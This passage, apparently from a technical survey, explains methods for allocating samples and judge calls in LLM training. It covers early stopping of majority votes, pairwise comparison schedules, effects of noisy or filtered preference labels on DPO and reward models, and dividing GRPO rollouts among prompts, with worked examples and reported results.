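All these rules let each response finish. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead stops responses midway. It has a model generate 512 responses to one problem in parallel. Every 2,048 tokens, the program adds a short instruction to each unfinished response to make the model give its current answer, then removes the instruction and lets the response continue.

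It is safe to stop if later switches can't overturn the leading answer. Consider one challenger. A response that abandons the leader can reduce its margin by two votes, because the leader loses one and the challenger may gain one. A response that currently supports some third answer can reduce the margin by one. A response that abandons the challenger increases the margin by at least one. If qⱼ is the probability that response j will switch, the basic rule stops when, for every challenger,

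margin ≥ 2 · Σqⱼ (leader's supporters) + Σqⱼ (others) − Σqⱼ (challenger's supporters)

Suppose the leader has 300 votes, the challenger has 150 and other answers have 62, a margin of 150. If every response has a 10% chance of switching, the right-hand side is 60 + 6 − 15 = 51, which is below the margin, so the lead is safe. At 40%, it is 205, which is above the margin, so the responses must continue. The rule also checks an imaginary challenger with no votes, in case a new answer appears later.

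Guaranteeing a 95% chance of matching the full vote requires the true switching probabilities and, when all 512 responses are still running, a further allowance of about 97 votes. The practical version leaves out this allowance. It also scales down the first two terms, because the responses that switch answers seldom all switch to the same one. It runs 16 responses to each problem to the end to set the scaling and estimate the probabilities.

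Chen and colleagues stored 4,096 responses from each of three models to each of 90 competition problems, then simulated runs by drawing 512 of these responses at a time. Their rule saved 25% to 47% of the tokens, depending on the model and the competition. Accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below the full vote to 0.8 points above it.

They also tested Parallel-Probe, which stops when the leading answer stays the same for several checks and cuts off responses whose answers keep differing from it. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one competition, stopping after three unchanged checks used 51% fewer tokens but cut accuracy from 70% to 35%. On one problem, 89% of the responses at first gave the same wrong answer, and the right answer became the leading answer only much later.

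Stopping on agreement worked well for finished answers in the replay by Liu and colleagues. Agreement among unfinished responses is much weaker evidence, because they can share an early mistake that many of them would later correct. The savings from stopping midway also depend on how the responses are used. A training run that needs only the voted answer can leave responses unfinished, but a method that trains on the responses would usually need complete ones.

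### Choosing which responses to compare

A judge that compares two responses at a time needs a schedule of which pairs to compare. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges that reason at length before each verdict, and tests two schedules for choosing among eight responses to each MATH problem. A knockout tournament among n responses takes n − 1 comparisons, or 7 for eight responses. A full round robin takes n(n − 1)/2, or 28, and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Either schedule can also use the majority of eight verdicts for each comparison.

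| Schedule | Judge calls | Right answers, 7B judge | Right answers, 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one verdict | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin, one verdict | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight verdicts | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight verdicts | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Using 32 times as many calls raised accuracy by about half a percentage point, while switching to the larger judge raised it by 1.8 points with 7 calls. Many of these problems probably had several right responses among the eight, and the judge only had to choose one of them.

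A knockout doesn't rank the losers, but GRPO needs a reward for every response, so *Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo ratings from matches between each of eight responses and four random opponents. That takes 32 matches, four more than a full round robin.

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, use the results so far to choose the next comparison. The same model writes the responses and compares them, using live calls and no training. The results go into a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each response i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

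P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where σ is again the logistic function. Fitting this model to all the comparisons gives an estimate and a standard deviation for each strength, so a win over a strong response counts for more than a win over a weak one.

*Double Thompson Sampling* then picks the next pairs. It draws a random value for each response from a normal distribution with that estimate and standard deviation, and matches the responses with the highest draws. Suppose the leader has an estimated strength of 1 and a well-tested weak response has an estimated strength of −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new response has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new response draws a higher value than the leader 17% of the time, and the weak one does so only about once in a million draws. The method therefore keeps testing responses that might still be the best and stops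 using calls on those that almost certainly aren't.

After each round, the model receives several strong responses with their estimated strengths and writes new ones. The model judges every pair in both orders, and the program discards the two verdicts if they disagree.

Karlekar and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 150 multiple-choice questions from MathBench. The accuracy of the top-rated response rose from 57% to 90% in ten rounds and eventually reached 94%, at least 20 percentage points above every other method they tried. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, their method reached 37.4% with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, more than 12 points above the other methods that revise responses repeatedly. On these problems, the revising methods also used a few public test cases as feedback.

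It is unclear how much the choice of pairs contributed to these gains, because the method also rewrites the responses. On MathBench, using the model's own comparisons to pick the best of several independent responses gave about the same accuracy as a majority vote. Rewriting also required 1,800 new responses per MathBench question (12 per round for 150 rounds), in addition to the comparisons.

Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method amplifies the judge's systematic biases, such as a preference for confident answers. Like DPO, the Bradley–Terry model can't represent cyclic preferences.

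### Dividing samples among prompts

The same budget may have to cover many prompts. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat each prompt as an arm and try to find at least one good response to as many prompts as possible. In each round, their basic algorithm samples a few responses to every remaining prompt and drops the prompts for which some response scores above a threshold, so the rest of the budget goes to unsolved prompts. With the same total budget, their algorithms outperformed baselines by up to 11.1 percentage points on MATH-500, 10.8 on the AIME 2025 competition and 11.2 on LiveCodeBench.

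Suppose five prompts have a pass rate of 80%, five have a pass rate of 10%, and the budget is 40 responses. Sampling four responses to each prompt solves 6.7 of the ten on average. If an exact checker lets us stop sampling a prompt as soon as it has a right response, the easy prompts use only about 6 of the 40 responses, and we solve about 8.2 prompts.

The threshold makes this method sensitive to scorer errors, because a wrong response with a high score permanently removes its prompt. Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimated pass rate. If a prompt has a true pass rate of 10% and is sampled one response at a time until one is right, the share of right responses averages 26%. A training run that reused these samples would have to correct for this bias.

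Zuo and Zhu drop prompts that no longer need samples. Ordinary elimination instead drops the ones that look least promising, which is a problem when every item counts. Bae tested this on 240 travelling-salesman problems, sampling an average of 100 routes for each. Half the problems had evenly scattered points, like those the networks trained on, and half had clustered points.

This version of successive halving first gave every problem 20 samples. It spent half of the remaining budget on rounds that repeatedly dropped the problems with the least apparent room for improvement, and the other half on the problems left at the end. Bae compared this with two rules that also began with 20 samples per problem. One divided the remaining budget in proportion to the relative distance between the median and the best route so far. The other fitted a curve to each problem's results and used it to predict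 the benefit of more samples. The table gives the reduction in the total optimality gap compared with an equal split, for each of the three networks.

| Method | Attention Model | Sym-NCO | POMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive halving | 6.1% | 10.0% | −7.6% |
| Simple statistic | 10.1% | 10.4% | −0.2% |
| Fitted curves | 14.4% | 14.5% | −1.4% |
| Best possible division | 16.4% | 15.7% | 0.5% |

Successive halving concentrated the budget on 30 to 60 of the 240 problems and left few samples for the rest. The Attention Model and Sym-NCO are much worse on clustered problems, so extra samples there helped enough to offset the losses elsewhere. POMO's results differed much less between clustered and other problems, so there was little to gain from moving samples between them.

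Diminishing returns explain why POMO's total got worse instead of staying the same. Suppose the gap on a problem is 10/√k percent after k samples. Two such problems with 100 samples each have gaps of 1%, for a total of 2%. If one gets 20 samples and the other 180, the gaps are 2.24% and 0.75%, and the total is almost 50% higher.

A set of prompts that all need reliable labels has the same structure, so halving the prompts would leave most of them with poor labels. Even the fitted curves, the best rule for the other two networks, made POMO perform slightly worse than an equal split did, because they exaggerated small differences between problems that would have gained about equally from more samples.

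## Training runs with wrong or filtered preference labels

A more accurate label is worth its extra samples only if it leads to a better model. Some researchers test this by corrupting a known share of the labels, training a model on them and measuring how much worse it performs. Others select or weight pairs so that wrong labels do less harm, which also changes what the model learns.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

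In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. They treated the scores of a much larger reward model as the truth, so they knew which labels were wrong. The small model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these at random into four pairs. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They measured the *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained model's response higher than one from the same model before DPO.

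When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra percentage point of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than one point. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by two to three points. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong, since the win rate was above 50%, but it made the model worse with 50% wrong.

A simple calculation gives a curve of the same shape. Suppose some habit makes responses slightly better, and the model has to learn this from many pairs. If a random share p of the labels is wrong, the average signal per label shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, while the noise hardly changes. Because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of labels, n corrupted labels are worth about

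n · (1 − 2p)²

uncorrupted ones. This leaves 64% of their value at 10% noise, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%.

The same formula gives the value of extra judge calls. If a judge is right 70% of the time on every pair, a label from one vote is worth 0.16 of a correct label, and a label from three votes is worth 0.32. Tripling the calls only doubles the value, so labeling three pairs once each is better if producing pairs uses none of the budget. If producing a pair uses more of the budget than about one judge call, three votes per pair are better. This calculation doesn't apply to a bias that repeats on every call.

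Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reported what looks like much greater tolerance of wrong labels. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy at picking the preferred response in held-out pairs.

One reason is that accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Suppose people prefer response A 90% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers A's share to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, so a reward model trained on them should become less confident but still pick A. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as the noise increased.

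The percentages also understate the loss, because guessing is right half the time. If the peak accuracy was 70%, a model that keeps 79% of it is right about 55% of the time, so its lead over guessing falls from 20 points to about 5.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models and DPO on the same scale. The researchers flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in two human-labelled datasets, one of helpful dialogue and one of Reddit summaries. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 then compared that response, or the DPO model's response, with one from the starting model. The table gives win rates in percent.

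| Starting model and task | Reward model, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | DPO, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

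Up to 20% flipped labels, each additional 10 percentage points lowered win rate by an average of 2.2 points with reward models and 3.5 points with DPO. Between 20% and 40%, both lost about 5 points. Reward models therefore tolerate light noise better than DPO, but the advantage disappears at higher noise when measured by the quality of the text they select.

These losses are smaller than those Gao and colleagues found, probably in part because the original labels already contained errors. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and 20% in the Reddit one. DPO then produced better models than it did with the original labels. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, randomly flipping 20% of them raises the total to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. Every ten points of flips then add only five points of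 noise, so the loss per point of added noise is twice the loss per point of flips in the table.

### When the errors aren't random

Gao and colleagues compared errors spread evenly over all pairs with two kinds of error that fall mostly on near ties. At the same noise rate, all three did about equal harm. This is surprising because mislabeling two nearly equal responses should do little harm. One possible reason is that a win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. Another is that at high noise rates the errors also reach pairs with wide gaps in quality.

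Methods built for random label noise can fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to length, so that shorter responses seemed better. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, a version of DPO designed to resist noise did worse than plain DPO.

Wang, Liu and colleagues designed another loss for random flips. Writing m for β · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)], the quantity inside the DPO loss, they minimise

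loss = −log( (e^m + a) / (e^m + 1) ), with a = η/(1 − η)

where η is the assumed share of wrong labels. With η = 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. At m = −4, where the model strongly disagrees with the label, plain DPO has a gradient of 0.98, while the new loss with η = 20% has a gradient of only 0.05. With 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss gave win rates of 71% to 86%, compared with 55% to 70% for plain DPO. It also did better without any flips.

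The drawback is that the loss treats strong disagreement between the model and a label as a sign that the label is bad, so the model learns almost nothing from a pair when the label is right and the model is confidently wrong. Protection against noise can also hurt performance when there is little noise. The method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) generally did worse than its competitors at low noise and beat plain DPO only at high noise.

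### Dropping the near ties

Gao and colleagues tried removing pairs with narrow gaps instead of changing the loss. They converted each gap into a probability with the logistic function and dropped the pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed over half the pairs but improved the trained model at every noise rate when the errors fell mostly on near ties. It didn't help when errors were spread evenly, because the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels as the full set. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse.

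This test favoured filtering because the filter measured gaps with the same large reward model that defined the correct labels. A real training loop has only the judge's estimate of the gap, and a biased judge's estimate can be large but in the wrong direction. On the other hand, the experiment didn't replace the dropped pairs. A team that can generate new pairs can keep the dataset the same size, though with this threshold each surviving pair uses more than twice as much of the sampling budget.

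### Pairing the best response with the worst

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gets wide gaps between paired responses by sampling more candidates. An existing preference model picks the best and worst of N responses to a prompt, and the two become a labelled pair for training a new reward model.

Their theorem concerns what happens as N grows. Let P be the true probability that one response is preferred to another and Q the preference model's estimate of it. Suppose Q is within ε of P for every possible pair. With enough responses, the selected pair has the highest Q of all, so

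P(selected pair) ≥ Q(selected pair) − ε ≥ Q(any pair) − ε ≥ P(any pair) − 2ε

If some pair has a true preference of 1, the label on the selected pair is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is 80% for ε = 0.1.

The bound's weakness is that ε must cover the error on every possible pair. Suppose Q is within 0.05 of the truth for almost every pair, but gives a fluent made-up answer a 99% chance of beating an honest one when the true chance is 10%. Then ε is 0.89, and the bound is below zero. A low average error doesn't help, because answers that Q badly overrates are more likely to appear and win as N grows.

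Pace and colleagues found no such effect up to N = 64. The table shows results on Reddit summaries with 11-billion-parameter models. The preference model learned from half of the available human labels. For the last column, each new reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate rating model compared that summary with a single ordinary one.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of its chosen summary |
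|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus generated pairs, N = 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best of N against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst, N = 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With N = 2, the preference model has to label every pair, including near ties, and training on its labels made the results slightly worse. The benefit grew with N and was similar to or greater than that of adding the other half of the human labels. The benefit was smaller on datasets where the preference model was less accurate. Keeping only the pairs the preference model was most confident about improved the results further.

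These experiments don't hold the budget fixed. Finding the best and worst of 64 responses by elimination takes 94 comparisons and produces one training pair. The same responses could make 32 separate pairs with one comparison each. The experiments therefore show that a pair chosen from 64 responses is better than a pair chosen from two, but not how it compares with 32 weaker pairs.

### How bad should the rejected response be?

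The lowest-scoring response is not the best choice for the rejected response in DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses under a reward model and increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200. The trained models didn't steadily improve, and several got worse.

They then took 200 responses per prompt and chose seven: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They tested all 21 possible pairings on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best results usually came from preferring a response two standard deviations above the mean to a response two standard deviations below it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval, about 3 points higher than the usual method of pairing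 the best response with the worst. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one a single standard deviation above it reached only 34.6%.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so a fairly small change in the rejected response made a difference. Training on pairs of the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The very worst responses may also have obvious faults that the model seldom produces, in which case the model learns little from a correct label.

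The narrow pairing's poor result could come from wrong labels or from training the model against good responses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The rejected response is one standard deviation above the mean, so DPO trains the model against a response that is better than 84% of what it writes.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all sampled responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. With this rule, more samples did improve the trained model, up to a point. The contrast with *West-of-N* may arise because *West-of-N* trains a reward model, which has to recognise terrible responses, while Xiao and colleagues train a policy, which gains little from learning to avoid responses it hardly ever writes.

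### Weighting pairs instead of dropping them

Self-consistency preference optimisation applies a softer version of margin selection to questions with short answers. It pairs a response that has a popular answer with one that has an unpopular answer, and weights the pair by the difference in their shares of the votes. If 9 of 16 responses agree on the chosen answer and 1 has the rejected answer, the weight is 8/16 = 0.5. With 3 votes against 1, it is 0.125. Pairs from scattered votes therefore have little influence, but a shared mistake can still have a lot, since a wrong answer with 13 votes against 3 for the right one gets a weight of 0.625.

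In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a judge using its own votes. The judge compares the same two responses eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 or −1. The average verdict is added to the average of the labels that the pair received earlier in training. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, and a sum of zero gives no label. For example, if the current votes average −0.25 and the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25 and the label is positive.

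An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.9 on five tests of judging before training. Training on majority votes alone raised the average to 71.7, about half the gain from training on supplied labels, which raised it to 72.5. With labels that also used earlier verdicts, the average reached 72.2. The complete method, which also rewards critiques that resemble one another, reached 73.5.

In *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues convert the agreement between a self-rewarding model's successive rankings into a number C from 0 to 1, and soften the labels by minimising

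C · loss(pair) + (1 − C) · loss(same pair with the order reversed)

With C = 0.9, the loss is smallest when the model's implied preference for the chosen response is 90%, so training does not push it higher. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions after each of two rounds of preference training.

| Labels | Llama-3, first round | Llama-3, second round | Llama-2, first round | Llama-2, second round |
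|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, ordinary | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Model's own, softened | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External reward model with answer keys | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.3% |

Before preference training, Llama-3 scored 80.2% and Llama-2 scored 49.4%. Softening, which makes a model learn more cautiously from bad labels, prevented Llama-2's collapse but raised its score only about one point above that starting level, while better labels raised it ten points.

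C is also an average over all prompts, so the method softens the label on a clear pair as much as on a doubtful one. Part of the benefit may come from discouraging overconfidence. The best fixed value of C found in a search gave 81.3% for Llama-3 and 50.0% for Llama-2 after the second round, so measuring agreement did help, especially for Llama-3.

### Labelling the near ties on purpose

Research on *active preference learning*, which chooses the pairs to label, can lead to the opposite advice. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model that orders every pair correctly. Their model describes each pair by a list of features, so a label on one pair also helps to predict others. At each step, a simple rule requests a label for the pair with the largest

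margin of error − |estimated difference in reward|

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.2 ± 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear, so the rule picks the second pair.

They analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the others have a difference of 1. Reducing uncertainty equally everywhere takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their experiments, the method also needed fewer labels than existing methods. They leave open whether the improved reward model leads to a better policy.

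The advice depends on who supplies the labels. Zhao and Jun assume that labels are random but follow the true preferences, so a label on a near tie still gives unbiased information. A judge's label on a near tie may reflect little more than the judge's own bias. Pace and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence generated labels improved their reward models, although an earlier study they cite found that dropping low-confidence human labels made reward models worse. They suggest that human labels on close pairs remain informative, and that losing data matters less when more is easy to generate.

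In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the response pairs that differ most in the model's own implicit score. In DPO runs that generated new responses throughout training, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

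Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful responses, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The drop under random selection varied greatly between runs, which suggests that a few runs collapsed.

Wide gaps also don't protect against a bad judge. Using a weak judge, Oh and colleagues trained some models that won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge but whose benchmark scores fell by more than 10 points. If the judge prefers a fault, the pairs with the widest gaps may be the ones that show the fault most clearly. Neither the judge's confidence nor a low training loss would reveal the problem, so a margin filter needs testing against human judgments or tasks with checkable answers.

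## Training runs that divide rollouts among prompts and steps

With an exact checker, the open question is which prompts should get more rollouts. Saturated groups, in which the responses are all right or all wrong, provide no training signal for GRPO, so a prompt is useful only if its group contains both right and wrong responses.

### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose a prompt has pass rate p and the model samples k independent responses to it. They are all right with probability p^k and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

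P(mixed) = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p. The last column of the table gives the average number of rollouts needed to get one mixed group if we sample groups of eight and throw away the saturated ones.

| Pass rate | Mixed, 8 responses | Mixed, 32 responses | Rollouts per mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 28% | 104 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 81% | 24 |
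| 10% or 90% | 57% | 97% | 14 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 8 |

Many saturated groups come from sampling too few responses rather than from impossible or trivial prompts. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 26.5% of problems in one try but 81.3% at least once in 256 tries. With 4 responses per prompt, 35.3% of groups contained only correct responses, compared with 10.2% with 256. Sampling 256 responses to every prompt would recover most of these groups, but it would use most of the budget on prompts that needed only a few.

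### Generating full groups and discarding some

DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, handles saturated groups with *dynamic sampling*. It generates a full group for each prompt, discards the saturated groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Every group in the update is then mixed, but the discarded rollouts take as much compute as the others. The average number of rollouts needed per usable group is k divided by the average chance of a mixed group. With k = 8, if half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half have 99%, each usable group takes an average of 15 rollouts instead of 8. This number rises as training makes more prompts easy.

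Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the model learns from. With eight responses per group, a prompt with a 50% pass rate enters the update almost every time it is drawn, while one with a 1% pass rate enters 8% of the time. Xiong and colleagues argue that this narrows training to prompts of medium difficulty. They tested trained models on 5,000 prompts from a hard training set. On the 63 easiest, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8% with DAPO and rose to 68.7% with ordinary GRPO. But on the 984 prompts that the original model failed 16 times in a row, DAPO did slightly better than GRPO (34.9% against 34.1%), so the evidence that DAPO neglects hard prompts is weak.

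### Stopping early or skipping the prompt

Often the first few responses already suggest that a group will be saturated. Suppose the first n of k responses all have the same outcome, and every pass rate was equally likely beforehand. Under this uniform prior, the chance that n responses are all wrong is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that k are is 1/(k + 1). After n wrong responses, the chance that the rest are wrong too is therefore (n + 1)/(k + 1), which leaves

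P(the full group is mixed) = (k − n) / (k + 1)

The same holds after n right responses. With k = 8, the chance of a mixed group is 44% after four identical outcomes and 22% after six, so stopping at four would abandon many useful groups. Early stopping works better if we know that extreme pass rates are common. In the pool above, where half the prompts have a pass rate of 99%, the chance of a mixed group is only 9% after four right responses in a row.

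In *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) use this formula to abandon groups partway through. The preprint is small, with every run on a single graphics processor, so its results are only illustrative here. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, early stopping reached an average accuracy of 53.3% with 0.49 million rollouts, and dynamic sampling reached 54.0% with 0.63 million. But selecting prompts by their predicted pass rates, without any trial rollouts, reached 53.1% with 0.15 million.

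The simplest prediction uses each prompt's own history. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts one such rule from earlier work, which counts how many of a prompt's most recent groups were saturated in a row. A prompt with a count of z gets a penalty of 1 − c^z, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.8, three saturated groups in a row give a penalty of 0.49. The rule requires no extra rollouts, but it can penalise prompts that the model is just beginning to solve. A prompt with a 5% pass rate has a 29% chance of getting only wrong answers in three consecutive groups of eight.

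Zhang and colleagues also argue that a mixed group isn't necessarily useful, because the training prompts may differ from the tasks the model will face. Their method uses feedback from a held-out set of target problems. It samples prompts more often if their updates improve performance on the target problems, and gives more rollouts to the prompts that most influence this choice. The owner of the target problems can calculate the feedback without revealing the problems.

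### Minimising the noise in the update

Once we have predicted pass rates, we still need a rule that turns them into numbers of rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues choose the numbers that make the update least noisy. They derive the variance of a prompt's contribution for two relatives of GRPO. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and RLOO subtracts the mean of the other responses' rewards. With rewards of 1 and −1 and n rollouts, the variances are

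Dr. GRPO: 4σ² · p(1 − p) · (n − 1)/n²

RLOO: 4σ² · p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

Here σ² measures how much the gradient's size varies between responses. The derivation assumes that this size is unrelated to whether the response is correct, and the allocation rule assumes that σ² is the same for every prompt.

For a fixed number of rollouts, the total RLOO variance is lowest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where n is a prompt's number of rollouts and p is its pass rate. Prompts with a pass rate near 50% therefore get the most rollouts. If three prompts with pass rates of 50%, 10% and 1% share 24 rollouts, they get 13, 8 and 3.

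However, variance can also be low because the responses provide little or no training signal. The Dr. GRPO formula gives a variance of zero for n = 1, because a single response's reward always equals the group mean, so the model learns nothing from it. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by requiring at least three rollouts per prompt. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% also has low variance, largely because most of its groups are saturated.

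Their method, VIP, predicts each prompt's pass rate from the results of prompts with similar text and updates the predictions after every batch. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. They compared VIP with an equal split under both Dr. GRPO and RLOO, making twelve comparisons. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was higher with VIP in all twelve, by a mean of 2.9 percentage points. On the 2025 AIME, it was higher in seven, the same in two and lower in three, with a mean gain of 1.3 points.

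These comparisons match the number of rollouts, and VIP added only about 1% to the training time. But the results look noisy. Doubling the rollouts under an equal split, which should help, lowered 2024 AIME accuracy from 18.0% to 14.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO. That change is as large as VIP's mean gain. At the smaller budget, this model solved 34% of the 2025 problems at least once in 32 tries with VIP, compared with 45% without VIP.

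Nguyen and colleagues also tried other allocation rules with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and RLOO. On the 2024 AIME, an equal split scored 3.4%, a rule based on the inverse of predicted accuracy 6.8%, VIP with a simpler predictor 7.0%, and VIP itself 9.7%. In a separate experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use a search tool. VIP raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2.5 to 7.2 points, depending on the test and the training method.

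### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

The variance rule favours prompts with pass rates near 50% because it serves the ordinary objective of raising the average pass rate. Xiong and colleagues instead maximise the average log of the pass rate. Raising one prompt from 1% to 2% then counts for as much as raising another from 50% to 100%, whereas under the ordinary objective it counts for only as much as raising the other from 50% to 51%.

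The gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p, so the log objective weights each prompt by 1/p. One way to apply this weight is to multiply the update by 1/p. This keeps the groups equal in size but doesn't help with a hard prompt whose responses are all wrong, because its update is zero. The other way is to sample hard prompts more. Sampling each prompt until K right responses appear takes K/p rollouts on average, which is proportional to 1/p and doesn't require estimating p.

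The change of objective also explains the disagreement with VIP. Xiong and colleagues show that minimising variance under the log objective makes the number of rollouts proportional to √((1 − p)/p), and that doing so under the ordinary objective would favour prompts with success rates near 50%, as VIP does.

The next table shows ways to divide 24 rollouts among the same three prompts when the pass rates are known and each prompt gets a whole number of rollouts. The division in the last row produces the highest average number of mixed groups.

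| Rule | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 1% | Mixed groups on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.64 |
| Lowest variance (RLOO) | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1.60 |
| Proportional to 1/√p | 2 | 5 | 17 | 1.07 |
| Proportional to 1/p, at least one each | 1 | 2 | 21 | 0.37 |
| Most mixed groups | 6 | 18 | 0 | 1.82 |

With a small budget, the 1/p rule allocates nearly all the rollouts to a prompt the model will probably fail anyway. Xiong and colleagues found a similar problem with the pure 1/p rule in training, which drew too many wrong responses and left too few rollouts for easier prompts. The version of their method that uses predicted pass rates therefore samples in proportion to 1/√p and multiplies the update by another 1/√p.

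Another version, which did best on all four models they tested, samples until it has enough right and enough wrong responses, up to 32 per prompt. It then trains on only four of them, two right and two wrong if possible. This selection changes the objective again. Compared with four responses chosen at random, it multiplies the prompt's weight by

½ · [ (1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p) ]

on average. This is 1 at a pass rate of 50% but 4.6 at both 10% and 90%, so easy prompts gain weight as well as hard ones. Their update formula includes a further factor of 1/p, which tilts the balance back toward hard prompts.

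The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over several sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Responses in the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 16 | 47.3% |
| DAPO | varies | varies | 45.9% |
| Sample until enough are right | over 4 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Sample until enough are right and wrong | about 8 to 10 | 4 | 47.6% |
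| Predicted pass rates | about 8 | about 8 | 46.5% |

Sampling until both kinds of response appear gained 1.5 points over GRPO with groups of eight, and using predicted pass rates gained 0.4, both with roughly the same number of rollouts as GRPO. On the other three models, sampling until both kinds appear gained 1.1 to 1.3 points over GRPO with only four rollouts per prompt, so some of that gain may come from the extra rollouts.

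The best method compares less favourably on training time. Each step took 290 seconds, against 102 seconds for GRPO at four rollouts, because the method samples in rounds and each round lasts until its slowest response finishes. Over 600 steps, that is about 48 hours instead of 17, so ordinary GRPO could have trained for almost three times as many steps in the same time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the method's steps took 1.6 times as long as GRPO's, a smaller gap partly because updating a larger model takes up more of each step.

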